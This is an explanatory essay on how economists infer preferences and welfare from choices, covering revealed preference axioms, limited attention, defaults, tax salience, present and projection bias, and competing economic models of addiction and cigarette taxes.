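# Inferring what people want from what they do, under bounded rationality and addiction

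## How economists read preferences from choices

Revealed preference is the ranking of options inferred from a person's choices. An option she picks ranks above the others she could have picked instead. Economists have used the idea since the 1930s to study demand. They also use it to judge policies, assuming that people do better when they get what they would choose. Designers of online platforms assume much the same when they treat clicks and viewing time as a guide to what users want.

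In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use a party to illustrate the difficulty of inferring preferences from choices. A guest has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps without thinking, and the host must decide whether to refill it. She may love crisps and want more, or she may hope he will move the bowl, even though she will keep eating if he doesn't. The bowl looks the same in both cases. If it had held salad, a refill would be a safe guess, but only because of what the host already knows about people and salad.

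A host who refills a guest's bowl of crisps because it is empty makes two inferences. The first is that she ranks eating crisps above leaving them, and the second is that eating them therefore serves her welfare, meaning how well her life goes by her own standards. Economists know exactly when purchases support a consistent ranking, but they have no comparable theorem linking that ranking to welfare.

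### The weak axiom

Paul Samuelson, an American economist, introduced revealed preference theory in 1938. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, it grew out of an attempt to rid economics of talk about preferences and work from behaviour alone. The theory starts from a list of shopping trips, each with the prices the shopper faced and the bundle of goods she bought. If she bought one bundle when she could have afforded another, she has revealed that she likes the first at least as well. Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference adds that she must not, on some other trip, buy the second bundle when she could have afforded the first.

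The lecture notes *Revealed Preference* (Zheng, 2018) give a numerical example that breaks the rule. The two goods can be called apples and loaves, and the two trips Monday and Tuesday.

| Prices | Cost of 10 apples and 1 loaf | Cost of 5 apples and 4 loaves |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: apples $2, loaves $2 | $22 (bought) | $18 |
| Tuesday: apples $1, loaves $2 | $12 | $13 (bought) |

On Monday the shopper spent $22 on a bundle heavy in apples. The other bundle would have left her $4 for more food, so if she prefers more food to less, she must rank the apple-heavy bundle strictly higher. On Tuesday she bought the other bundle, although the apple-heavy one was a dollar cheaper, so by the same reasoning she must rank the apple-heavy bundle strictly lower. No fixed ranking that favors more food over less can explain both purchases.

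### Longer cycles and Afriat's theorem

With only two goods, comparing purchases in pairs catches every inconsistency, a result that *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) credits to a 1958 paper by Rose. With three goods it does not. Another of Zheng's examples has three trips, on which the shopper buys bundles A, B and C:

- A cost $46 when she bought it, and C would also have cost $46. So A is at least as good as C.
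- C cost $23 when she bought it, and B would have cost $22. So C is better than B.
- B cost $41 when she bought it, and A would have cost $39. So B is better than A.

No two of these choices contradict each other directly, so the data satisfy the weak axiom, but the ranking is circular. A shopper like this can compare any two bundles, as *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) points out, but her comparisons do not form a single order from best to worst.

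*Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) states the generalised axiom of revealed preference using two relations. x R y means that the shopper bought bundle x when bundle y cost no more, and x P y means that she bought x when y cost strictly less. The axiom forbids any chain x₁ R x₂ R … R xₖ, of any length, where xₖ P x₁.

Anyone who maximises a utility function (a score for each bundle that rises with the quantities in it) must obey this rule, since a forbidden chain would make the score of x₁ higher than itself. The surprise is that the converse also holds. Samuelson, and Hendrik Houthakker after him in 1950, had supposed that the economist could observe a consumer's whole demand function, her purchases at every possible price. Sydney Afriat needed only a finite list of purchases, as Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach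 to Revealed Preference Theory*, recount. His theorem of 1967 establishes that whenever such a list satisfies the generalised axiom, some continuous, concave and increasing utility function exists for which every purchase was the best the shopper could afford. (Concave means, roughly, that extra units add less and less.)

The proof builds the function. For each trip t it finds a score uₜ for the bundle bought and a positive number λₜ, which behaves like the value of an extra dollar on that trip, such that for every pair of trips

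uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ × (cost of bundle s at trip t's prices − cost of bundle t at those prices).

A third observation in Zheng's apples-and-loaves data illustrates the construction. On Wednesday, say, apples cost $2 and loaves $1, and the shopper buys five of each for $15. Monday's bundle would have cost her $21, which she didn't have, so her Monday and Wednesday choices don't conflict. If Monday's bundle gets a score of 2, Wednesday's a score of 0, and both λs are 1, the inequalities hold, and the utility of a apples and b loaves is the smaller of 2a + 2b − 20 and 2a + b − 15. Her purchases then score 2 on Monday and 0 on Wednesday, the highest scores possible with her budgets of $22 and $15.

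Many other functions also fit her purchases. If Monday's bundle is given a score of 5 instead, the inequalities still hold, but the ranking of bundles she never bought changes. For example, nine apples and a loaf tied with five of each under the old function but rank higher under the new one. The theorem therefore shows only that the shopper behaves as if she were maximising something, and that her purchases narrow down what that might be.

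Dziewulski and colleagues note that a shopper who was indifferent between all bundles could have made any purchases, so revealed preference tests can rule something out only if the economist assumes that she would always like a little more of something. The economist must also decide what counts as the same option on two occasions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a visitor who stays at a friend's house for tea when the alternative is going home. On his next visit, the friend offers him tea or cocaine, and he goes home. His choices violate the version of the weak axiom that applies to menus of options, because adding cocaine should not make him choose home over tea. But they are sensible, because he learned something about his friend from the offer.

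### From a consistent ranking to welfare

Even if a person's purchases pass every consistency test, the thing she ranks higher may not be better for her. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, quotes Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson, who say that preferences are reliable signs of welfare if people are trying to benefit themselves and are good judges of what benefits them. Consistent purchases do not show that a person meets either condition.

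A person's choices can be consistent even when they rest on a false belief, as long as the belief does not change. Suppose a man buys a herbal tonic because he believes it lowers his blood pressure, when it actually raises it. He buys more when the price falls and less when it rises, and his choices never contradict each other. An economist can write down a utility function that fits all his purchases and treats the tonic as a good, even though each bottle damages the health he is trying to protect. If he learned the truth and stopped buying, that change could make him fail a consistency test that pooled his purchases from before and after.

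Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, give the extreme example of a person who, through some fault in his mental "operating system", always picks the option that makes him least happy. His choices are consistent, but the ranking they reveal is the reverse of his real one. Their other example is more realistic. Someone receives two job applicants' files in a pile and takes the top one because of its position, without reading either. An observer who thinks he was choosing between candidates will conclude that he preferred the one on top.

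Herbert Simon's theory of bounded rationality holds that people have limited information, time and ability to calculate, so they use workable rules instead of searching for the best option. In satisficing, a rule he described in 1955, a person goes through the options in order and takes the first that is good enough. This can look exactly like maximising. Suppose a renter always goes down a website's list of flats in the same order and takes the first acceptable one. She will choose consistently from any selection of those flats, but the ranking her choices reveal among the acceptable ones will be the website's.

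Daniel Kahneman distinguished decision utility from experienced utility. Decision utility is the weight an option carries in a person's choice, which an economist can infer from behaviour. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels to that person. The two can differ when someone holds a false belief, overlooks an option or is swayed by the immediate moment, so measuring experienced utility requires evidence other than the choice.

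Habits make today's choice depend partly on past choices, whereas the tests above assume one fixed ranking behind all the purchases. A habit is behaviour that has been repeated until a familiar setting is enough to start it with little thought. Economists also use the word for any case in which past consumption increases the desire for more. In addiction, a person finds it hard to stop or cut down even when the use is doing harm, and often while wishing to stop. Economists disagree about how far an addict's use still reveals what the addict wants.

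The other condition, that people are trying to benefit themselves, fails more often than textbook examples of shoppers suggest. People also choose out of concern for others, from a sense of justice, or because they have made a promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore concludes that a concept of preference broad enough to explain all of a person's choices is too broad to measure her own good. Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, thinks that welfare economics is deadlocked because it has confused two senses of "preference".

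### Two readings of choice-based welfare

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) distinguish two things economists can mean when they judge policies by people's choices. The first is that people have underlying objectives, welfare consists in achieving them, and choices are evidence of what those objectives are. The second is that welfare is defined by choice itself. In this view, ranking x above y means only that the person chooses x, and not y, when offered both, and there is no further fact that could make the ranking right or wrong.

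The evidential reading is closer to common sense, but it has a problem that no amount of data can solve. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, imagines a man who can split a cash prize equally with a partner or keep it all. He splits it to avoid feeling guilty. He might still be happiest if someone else forced him to take the whole prize, because he would be richer and blameless. Asking him whether he wants this doesn't help, because he would then be responsible for saying yes.

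Bernheim puts the case in a formula. Let the man's well-being from an option x be

f(x) − α[max g − g(x)],

where f(x) is what the option does for him apart from guilt, g(x) is how virtuous it is, max g is the virtue of the best option open to him, and α is the weight of guilt. If α is very large he always takes the most virtuous option, and his choices satisfy all the standard axioms. The bracket is then zero, so his well-being equals f(x), about which his choices have revealed nothing. An economist can escape by assuming that well-being depends only on what a person ends up with and never on what else he could have had. But choices cannot test that assumption, and anyone who has felt tempted or guilty has some reason to doubt it.

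Bernheim and Rangel therefore take the definitional reading. This reading requires no account of hidden objectives, but it does require a reason for deferring to choice, and Bernheim mentions several. Choices may be good proxies for well-being, though this reason relies on the evidential reading again. A general policy of deference may make people better off by improving how they are governed, even if it works badly in particular cases. Or choice may deserve respect for its own sake. The argument about governance looks the strongest, since a rule can be good overall even if it fails the man with the tonic. Respect for choice as such is harder to defend in the case of the person who always picks what makes him least happy.

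Rubinstein and Salant doubt that economists can keep to the definitional reading. They describe a game in which two players each choose a or b. Both do best if both choose a, fairly well if both choose b, and badly if they differ. Economists readily say that a pair stuck at b would be better off at a. But neither player controls the other's move, so no choice in the game reveals that either player prefers both choosing a to both choosing b. Economists are therefore relying on a notion of what the players want that is separate from what they do.

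If choices are evidence of what people want, the host at the party has to judge how good a sign the empty bowl is of his guest's wishes, and it is probably a poor one. If choices define her welfare, he also has to consider what else she chooses. Suppose she had asked him that afternoon to keep the crisps away from her. She has then chosen both to avoid the crisps and to eat them, so he can't yet decide what to do with the bowl just by respecting her choices.

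## How limited attention, framing and present bias break the inference

The guest at the party asked her host to keep the crisps away and then ate them. No fixed ranking of eating them and leaving them explains both choices, so something else must have affected at least one of them. She may have overlooked the salad at the far end of the table, just eaten what the host had put within reach, or given the crisps more weight once she could have them immediately. Economists study these as limited attention, framing and present bias, and each can mislead an observer about what she wants.

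### Options that go unnoticed

An economist who infers a ranking from a purchase assumes that the shopper knew about the other products. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) gives the example of someone who looks only at the first page of search results and picks the best item on it. Her favourite may be on the second page. She has a stable ranking and follows it, but her choice doesn't show how she ranks the items she didn't see.

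In their model, a person facing a set of options S notices only some of them, a subset called Γ(S), and picks the one she ranks highest among those. Without some limit on what she might overlook, the model would be useless, because an economist could reconcile any choice with any ranking by supposing that she saw only the thing she picked. So they add a condition. If she doesn't notice an option x, taking it away does not change what she notices:

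Γ(S) = Γ(S without x) whenever x is not in Γ(S).

If someone doesn't know that a product exists, removing it can't change which other products she considers. The condition also holds for a buyer who considers only the three cheapest suppliers, since losing the fifth cheapest leaves her list unchanged. It can fail on a crowded shelf, where removing one overlooked product may help a shopper notice another.

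Suppose a diner eats at a restaurant that serves two or three dishes each day, always from the same set. Her orders fit two different rankings of the dishes, depending on which ones she notices.

| On the menu | She orders | What she notices if she ranks soup > curry > pasta | What she notices if she ranks curry > pasta > soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curry, pasta, soup | Curry | Curry, pasta | All three |
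| Curry, pasta | Curry | Both | Both |
| Pasta, soup | Pasta | Pasta | Both |
| Curry, soup | Soup | Both | Soup |

Her orders form a cycle. Soup may be her favourite, but she overlooks it whenever pasta is on the menu. Or soup may be her least favourite, and she orders it only because she overlooks the curry when there is no pasta. Even though she has twice ordered something else when soup was available, an observer can't tell which explanation is right.

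The observer can tell that she prefers curry to pasta. When the restaurant takes pasta off the full menu, she switches from curry to soup. If she hadn't noticed the pasta, its removal would have left her looking at the same dishes as before, and she would have ordered curry again. So she must have noticed the pasta and still chosen curry. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that, under their condition, everything her choices alone can reveal about her ranking comes from switches like this one, either directly or by transitivity.

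Oddly, this means that perfectly consistent choices reveal nothing about what a person wants. Someone whose choices satisfy the weak axiom never changes her choice when an option she didn't pick is removed. She may have compared every option or taken the only one she looked at. To tell which, an observer needs other evidence, such as eye-tracking or a record of the pages she opened.

Ignoring attention can also reverse the inferred ranking. Masatlioglu and colleagues describe a supermarket with two aisles, each with room for two products. Suppose a customer likes granola, muesli, oats and cornflakes, in that order, but only ever walks down the first aisle. The shop puts cornflakes and oats there whenever it has them. Muesli can't share an aisle with cornflakes, because both come in large boxes, and granola goes in the first aisle only if there is a place left. The customer therefore never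 buys muesli while cornflakes are in stock, and if the shop has only those two, she buys cornflakes. She appears to prefer cornflakes to muesli, and the cautious criterion that Bernheim and Rangel propose for conflicting choices gives the same answer.

Her true ranking can be inferred from her switches. With all four products in stock, she buys oats. When the cornflakes sell out, muesli moves into the first aisle and she buys that instead, so she must rank oats above cornflakes. When the oats sell out too, granola moves in and she buys it, so she must rank muesli above oats. She therefore ranks muesli above cornflakes.

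### Defaults and price tags

A frame, or ancillary condition, is a feature of the choice setting that can change what a person picks without changing the options. One example is a default, the outcome people get if they do nothing.

In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied a large American company that changed how employees joined its 401(k), a retirement savings plan run through the employer. Until April 1998, new employees had to sign up. After that, the company enrolled them unless they opted out, and put 3% of their pay into a money market fund, a low-risk investment with low returns. By mid-1999, 86% of those hired in the year after the change were in the plan, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before, even though the earlier group had had longer to join. Many of the newer employees kept the 3% rate and the money market fund, a combination that few earlier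 recruits had picked.

An observer who saw only the newer employees might conclude that most wanted to save 3% of their pay in a cautious fund, while one who saw only the earlier group might conclude that half did not want to use the plan at all. People hired a year apart are unlikely to have differed so much in what they wanted. Madrian and Shea attribute the effect partly to inertia and partly to employees' taking the default as investment advice. If an employee reads 3% as a recommendation, her choice at least reflects a belief about what is good for her, even if the company did not intend it as advice. But it is hard to say that an employee who never got round to the form chose 3% at all.

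Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009), in *Salience and Taxation*, ran an experiment on price tags at a supermarket in northern California. Shelf prices in most American shops leave out sales tax, which the cashier adds at the till. For three weeks in early 2006, the researchers attached a second tag to about 750 cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorants, showing the price with the 7.375% tax included. They compared sales of these items with sales of other toiletries in the same shop and with sales at two similar shops nearby. The tags reduced weekly sales per product category by about 2.2 items, or 7.6%, from a base of 29.

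The researchers estimate that a 1% price rise reduces sales of these goods by 1.59%, so a real price rise of 7.375% would have reduced them by 11.7%. The tags reduced sales by 7.6%, about two-thirds as much, although they didn't change what shoppers paid. Shoppers had therefore been taking only about a third of the tax into account (1 − 7.6/11.7 = 0.35), even though they generally knew which products were taxed. When the researchers surveyed grocery shoppers, the median respondent knew whether the tax applied to seven of the eight products on the list.

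Three weeks in one shop is not much evidence, and 750 new tags might have discouraged some shoppers for other reasons. When the researchers repeated their calculation on thousands of combinations of shops, weeks and products with no new tags, about 7% showed a fall in quantity at least as large. But they found the same pattern in beer sales across American states from 1970 to 2003. A 1% price rise reduced beer consumption by 0.87% when it came from excise tax, which the shelf price includes, but by only 0.20% when it came from sales tax. The gap persisted over three-year periods. Sales tax also makes other goods more expensive, which could explain part of the gap, but people responded little to sales tax even in states that exempt food.

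Suppose a lipstick has a shelf price of $5 and costs $5.37 with tax, and a shopper would pay at most $5.20 for it. She buys it if she forgets the tax and leaves it if a tag shows the full price. An economist who saw only the purchase she made without the tag would wrongly conclude that the lipstick was worth at least $5.37 to her. Chetty and colleagues infer what shoppers want from the choices they make when they can see the full price. That is reasonable here, because the tag only adds a true fact about the price. It is harder to say which of the two retirement defaults reveals what employees want.

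### Weighing now against later

Present bias means giving extra weight to the immediate moment over all later ones. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, set out the formula that economists usually use for it, known as quasi-hyperbolic discounting. At time t, a person values what lies ahead as

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …),

where each u is how good or bad that period is for him when he lives through it. The number δ is ordinary patience, and it applies again for each further period of delay. The number β is a single extra discount on everything that isn't happening now. If β is 1, the person sticks to his plans unless he learns something new. If it is below 1, he is present-biased.

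Discounting every day at the same rate can't explain the short-term impatience that β captures. Someone who cares 1% less about each day than about the day before it would give a day one year away a weight of 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 0.026. He would care about 40 times as much about today as about that day, and O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that nobody does. They conclude that any noticeable impatience over a day or a week is evidence of present bias.

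Suppose a man values an evening of scrolling on his phone at 10 and the next day's tiredness at −15, each measured when it occurs. Let β be 0.5 and δ be 1. In the evening, the pleasure counts in full and the tiredness counts half, so scrolling is worth 10 − 7.5 = 2.5, and he scrolls. If he decided a day ahead, both would lie in the future, so scrolling would be worth 0.5 × (10 − 15) = −2.5, and he would choose not to scroll.

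The company that runs the app sees only his evening choices, and he chooses to scroll every night. An analyst could easily conclude that he prefers scrolling to going to bed. O'Donoghue and Rabin would judge his welfare by setting β to 1, which makes each evening's scrolling a loss of 5, though they acknowledge that economists have not agreed on a criterion.

What he does a day ahead also depends on whether he foresees that he will give in. Suppose the man can lock his phone away for the following evening, but arranging this takes some trouble now, which he counts as a loss of 1. If he is sophisticated, meaning that he knows he will give in, he compares a loss of 1 with a loss of 2.5 and uses the lock. The lock is then a commitment device, an arrangement by which a person restricts or penalises his own later choices. If he is naive, meaning that he expects to stick to his current plan, he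 sees no reason to take the trouble, and the next evening he scrolls. An observer may take his refusal of the lock as a sign that he is happy with his evenings, when he only failed to predict that he would scroll.

Most people are probably somewhere between fully naive and fully sophisticated. Someone who has predicted hundreds of times that she will start her diet tomorrow can't be fully sophisticated. But some people pay for a lock because they expect to give in, which a fully naive person wouldn't do. O'Donoghue and Rabin report that economists have struggled to measure how naive people are.

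Measuring β also takes care, because the formula applies to experiences, not payments. A person with savings doesn't have to spend money on the day he receives it, so his choice between $10 today and $11 next week may reveal little about his patience. O'Donoghue and Rabin cite an experiment in which Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger compared choices about money with choices about when to do unpleasant work and found present bias only in the choices about work.

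### Mispredicting one's own tastes

People can also break their plans without any present bias, because their tastes change more than they expect. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that people exaggerate how much their future tastes will resemble their current ones. They write u(c, s) for the value of consuming c in state s, where the state might be hunger, mood or addiction. A person now in state s′ who tries to predict that value arrives at

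(1 − α) × u(c, s) + α × u(c, s′).

If α is 0, she predicts correctly, and if it is 1, she expects to feel just as she does now.

Their clearest evidence comes from an experiment that Read and van Leeuwen published in 1998. Office workers chose a snack to receive a week later, either just after lunch, when they would be full, or late in the afternoon, when they would be hungry. The researchers also varied whether the workers were hungry or full when they chose. These are the shares who picked an unhealthy snack, such as a chocolate bar:

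| | Expecting to be hungry | Expecting to be full |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

The workers whose hunger would be the same on both occasions serve as the benchmark, since they had no change to predict. Among workers who expected to be full, 42% of those who were hungry when they chose picked an unhealthy snack, compared with 26% of those who were already full. Among workers who expected to be hungry, 56% of those who were full when they chose picked an unhealthy snack, compared with 78% of those who were already hungry. The workers whose hunger would change allowed for the change, but not enough.

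Projection bias is a reason to be cautious about trusting what people choose in advance, even when temptation is far away. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a 1988 study by Slevin and others in which 10% of healthy people said they would accept gruelling chemotherapy to live three months longer, compared with 42% of cancer patients. The two groups contained different people, so the gap does not prove that the healthy people were wrong about what they would want if they had cancer. But if they were, a doctor who relied on instructions they had written while healthy might withhold treatment they would come to want.

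### The same choices, opposite rankings

O'Donoghue and Rabin describe shoppers who keep buying snacks in small packets, although large ones would be cheaper. Such a shopper may be protecting herself because she knows she would finish a large packet. Or she may keep underestimating how hungry she will be at home. A large packet would be bad for her in the first case but good for her in the second.

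The man with the phone presents the same difficulty. Suppose he has no present bias (β = 1) but does have projection bias (α = 0.5). In the evenings he is lonely, and scrolling is worth 18 to him. A day ahead, he is at work among friends, and in that state scrolling would be worth only 4. He therefore predicts a value of 0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × 4 = 11, which is less than the 15 he would lose by scrolling, so he plans not to scroll and doesn't use the lock. When the evening comes, scrolling is worth 18, so he scrolls. He has made the same choices as the naive man with present bias, but each evening of scrolling leaves him better off by 3, whereas it left the present-biased man worse off by 5.

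Asking these two men a day ahead, when both were lonely, could tell them apart. The man with projection bias would choose to scroll, and the man with present bias would still refuse. Bernheim shows that in other cases no such question exists. Suppose again that the present-biased man has a β of 0.5 and a δ of 1. On the usual reading, he really cares about all days equally, and the pull of the moment distorts his choices. Bernheim's alternative is that he really cares half as much about each day as about the one before, and an irrational anxiety about the distant future distorts his choices.

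On that reading, he is right to scroll in the evening, because it is worth 10 − 0.5 × 15 = 2.5 by his own standards. His mistake is to turn scrolling down a day ahead. At that point it is really worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.25 × 15 = 1.25, but he gives the tiredness a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.25. Both readings use the same formula for what he does, so they predict the same choice in every situation. An economist could therefore never tell from his choices whether he was better off with the phone or without it.

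## Addiction as rational choice, present bias or temptation

Cigarettes raise the same difficulty as the man's phone, with more at stake. A smoker buys a packet, says she would like to stop, and buys another the next day. Economists have explained this as a sensible plan, as present bias and as a struggle with temptation. All three fit much of what smokers do, but they have different implications for whether a cigarette tax helps or hurts smokers.

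### Becker and Murphy's rational addict

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, assume that an addict has stable preferences, foresees the consequences of her choices and follows the plan that is best for her over her whole life. What makes a good addictive is that past use changes the value of present use. They sum up past use in a stock, S, which grows with consumption, c, and fades at a rate d:

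change in S = c − dS.

If someone smokes 20 cigarettes a day and a tenth of her stock fades each day, the stock settles at 200. If she stops, it shrinks by a tenth a day.

A larger stock makes her worse off however much she smokes, because her health is poorer and each cigarette satisfies her less. But it also increases how much she gains from smoking one more cigarette instead of going without. A rational smoker sets this gain against the full price of the cigarette, which is what the shop charges plus the value of the harm it will do her later. As her stock grows, both the gain and the full price rise. If the gain rises faster, smoking more today leads her to smoke more tomorrow. Becker and Murphy call this adjacent complementarity, and they define a good as potentially addictive for a person when it holds. The condition is

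(r + 2d) × k > m,

where r is the rate at which she discounts the future, k is how much each unit of stock adds to the value of another cigarette, and m is how much faster the harm mounts with each unit. Impatient people have a higher r, so they are more prone to addiction.

When the complementarity is strong, there is a tipping point. A person's use falls to zero below it and rises to a high level above it. A temporary shock can therefore have permanent effects. A soldier who takes heroin under the stress of war may build up enough stock to stay addicted when he comes home. Strong addictions also have to end abruptly. A cigarette today is worth less to someone who won't be smoking tomorrow, so a smoker who has decided to stop does best to stop at once.

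Becker and Murphy's theory allows for unhappy addicts. People often become addicted after a divorce or losing a job, and the theory implies they would be even unhappier if someone kept the drug from them. In their view, a smoker who says she wants to stop but can't is like a single person who says he wants to marry but can't. Each will act once they find a way to make the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and a smoker may try several methods before one works.

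If this is right, a tax on cigarettes can only hurt her, leaving aside any effects on other people. She could have smoked the same amount before the tax and had money left over. Even if the government refunds everything she pays in tax, she ends up with a plan she could have afforded before and turned down. The case for the tax then depends on the harm smokers do to others. Gruber notes in *smoking internalities* that this harm is fairly small by most measures, because smokers pay Social Security taxes throughout their working lives and often die before collecting much of the pension.

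### Do smokers respond to future prices?

A rational addict should respond now to future prices. Suppose a smoker is thinking about this year and next. Smoking this year is worth 4 to her, after paying for the cigarettes. If she stops now, her cravings will be gone by next year, and that year will be worth 0. If she carries on, she will be less healthy next year and will crave cigarettes so badly that her best option will be to keep smoking, and that year will be worth −3. Carrying on is therefore worth 4 − 3 = 1 in total, compared with 0 for stopping, so she smokes.

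Now the government announces a tax that will cost her 6 next year if she is still smoking. If she smokes this year, going without cigarettes next year would be even worse for her than paying the tax, so carrying on is now worth 4 − 9 = −5. She stops this year, before paying any of the tax. Someone who ignored the future would have kept smoking until the tax arrived.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994) looked for this response in American data. They found that people smoked less when future prices were higher, as the theory predicts. A lasting price change also had almost twice as much effect in the long run as in the short run, which makes sense if the stock takes time to adjust.

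In *Is Addiction “Rational”?* (2001), Gruber and Köszegi doubted that this test had measured foresight. It compared smoking in one year with prices in the next, but only eight of 160 state tax increases between 1973 and 1996 became law at least a year before they took effect, so smokers could hardly have planned for the others. The states that raised taxes may also have been those where smoking was already declining, which would produce the same pattern without foresight. When Gruber and Köszegi allowed each state its own trend, the result reversed, and higher taxes next year went with more smoking this year.

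They therefore looked at the months between a tax increase becoming law and taking effect. Sales figures are misleading here because people stock up before the price rises. In California, sales rose from 6.68 packs a person in November 1988 to 8.71 in December, just before a 25-cent tax increase, and then fell to about 6. So they used birth certificates, which recorded how much each new mother smoked, for births in most states from 1989 to 1996. An announced tax that would raise the price by 10% reduced the mothers' smoking by about 1.8% before it took effect.

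New mothers are an unusual group of smokers, and some may have become less willing to admit to smoking when a tax was in the news. Gruber and Köszegi checked Boston newspapers around two Massachusetts tax increases and found no extra anti-smoking advertising. Their study is much better evidence of foresight than the yearly comparison, and it counts against any theory in which smokers ignore the future.

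### Present-biased smokers pass the same test

A person can look ahead and still fail to stick to her plans. Gruber and Köszegi added present bias to Becker and Murphy's model, using the β and δ formula, and found that the addict still smokes less now when she expects a higher price later, provided the good is addictive enough. She expects to smoke less after the price rises, which makes smoking less attractive now.

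The theories can agree closely, as the two-year example shows. The second smoker below has a β of 0.5, so she gives next year only half its proper weight, but smoking this year would also leave her worse off next year than it would leave the first smoker.

| | Rational smoker (β = 1) | Present-biased smoker (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of smoking this year | 4 | 4 |
| Next year, if she carries on | −3 | −6 |
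| Next year, if she carries on and pays the tax | −9 | −12 |
| How she rates carrying on, with no tax | 4 − 3 = 1 | 4 − 0.5 × 6 = 1 |
| How she rates carrying on, once she knows of the tax | 4 − 9 = −5 | 4 − 0.5 × 12 = −2 |
| What she does | Smokes, but stops at the announcement | Smokes, but stops at the announcement |
| Effect of the tax on her welfare, counting both years fully | Loses 1 | Gains 2 |

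An observer who sees both women stop on the same day can't tell which of them the tax has helped. In principle, one could estimate β by comparing how strongly people respond to near and distant price changes, but Gruber and Köszegi's estimates were too imprecise for this.

They rely instead on evidence that smokers struggle to carry out their plans. Of American high school seniors who smoked, 56% said they would not be smoking in five years, but only 31% of that group had stopped by then. Among seniors who smoked more than a pack a day, 74% of those who expected to stop were smoking five years later, compared with 72% of those who expected to continue. Adult smokers tried to quit about once every eight and a half months, and more than half of serious attempts failed within a week. Becker and Murphy could reply that these people were still looking for a method that worked, but that seems a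 poor explanation of the students' forecasts, which were wrong about whether they would quit as well as how.

Some smokers also punish themselves for smoking. In one study, they tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette above a daily limit. A rational addict might pay for nicotine gum, because it makes going without cigarettes easier. But she has no reason to punish herself for smoking, since she already smokes only when it is worth it to her.

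### A tax for the harm smokers do themselves

An internality is a harm that people do to themselves and fail to take into account when choosing. Gruber and Köszegi put a price on the internality of smoking, counting only early death. They value a worker's life at $6.4 million, which makes an extra year at the end of it worth about $99,000, and they assume that smoking shortens life by 6.1 years. Spread over a lifetime of smoking, the loss comes to $30.45 a pack.

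A smoker with a β of 0.9 from one month to the next ignores a tenth of that harm, or about $3.05. The best tax is smaller, because someone who foresees her lapses already smokes less now to restrain herself later. With a δ of 1, the formula is

tax = (1 − β) × $30.45 × [1 − (1 − d)(1 + λ)] / [1 − (1 − d)(1 + (1 − β)λ)],

where d is the share of the stock that fades each month and λ is how much more she smokes for each extra unit of stock. If d is 0.6 and λ is 0.7, the fraction is 0.56 and the tax is $1.70 a pack. Across the values they tried, it ran from $0.33 to $2.89. Smokers adjusted to price changes too quickly to fit the lowest figure, so Gruber and Köszegi settled on a minimum of roughly a dollar. State and federal taxes together averaged 65 cents at the time.

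The $1.70 figure depends heavily on β, which comes from psychological experiments, not from smokers' purchases. With a β of 0.95, the same calculation gives about 83 cents. The 6.1 years is the average gap in lifespan between smokers and non-smokers, who differ in other ways too, so smoking may not account for all of it and the estimate may be too high. But leaving out years of illness lowers the estimate, and so does assuming that smokers foresee their lapses, because naive smokers would need a higher tax.

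*Cigarette Taxes with Endogenous Addictiveness* points out that smokers who foresee temptation would not need a tax if they could restrict their own future access to cigarettes. Gruber and Köszegi doubt that the market would let them do this. If one company sold an injection that made smoking painful, another could profit by selling a drug to cancel its effect.

### Temptation and the cost of resisting it

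Gul and Pesendorfer (2004), in *Harmful Addiction*, start from a person's preferences over menus, meaning the sets of options she might later choose from. In standard theory, an extra option can never hurt, because she can ignore it. In theirs, she may prefer to spend the evening in a house with no cigarettes, even if she wouldn't smoke any that were there, because resisting them is unpleasant. For a single evening, the value of a menu is

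the highest value of u(x) + σv(x) on the menu − the highest value of σv(y) on the menu.

Here u represents how the person would rank the options if she could commit in advance, v measures how tempting each one is, and σ is the strength of temptation. She picks the option x with the highest u + σv. If a more tempting option y was available, the difference between σv(y) and σv(x) is the utility she loses by resisting it. A drug is addictive if using more of it raises σ later, so that she more often chooses something other than what she would have committed to.

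Suppose abstaining has a u of 10 and a v of 0, while smoking has a u of 4 and a v of 5. If σ is 1, she compares 10 with 4 + 5 = 9 and abstains, but resisting costs her 5, so the evening is worth only 5. After years of smoking, σ has risen to 2. Smoking now scores 4 + 10 = 14, and she gives in. A tax that lowers the u of smoking by 5 would stop her, but look at her welfare:

| With σ = 2 | What she does | Her welfare |
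|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes available, no tax | Smokes | 14 − 10 = 4 |
| Cigarettes available, tax of 5 | Abstains | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| No cigarettes available | Abstains | 10 |

The tax gets her to stop but makes her worse off, because the cigarettes are still available and she now has to resist them. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that, in their model, a tax that leaves the drug affordable never helps, while a limit on how much of it people can get helps them if they would choose to commit to taking none. A limit above what someone currently takes can even increase her use, because it weakens future temptation, so taking more today does her less harm later. The amount people consume is therefore a poor measure of whether a drug policy has worked.

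These results depend on assuming that temptation comes from the most a person could consume now, whatever it costs. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that a tax might help in a more general version of the model, where price can affect temptation. That version would better describe anyone who finds a $20 packet of cigarettes less tempting than a $5 one.

Their model also predicts the response to future prices. Someone who expects to smoke less after a price rise expects to have to resist temptation more. Smoking now would make resisting harder later, so she cuts down in advance.

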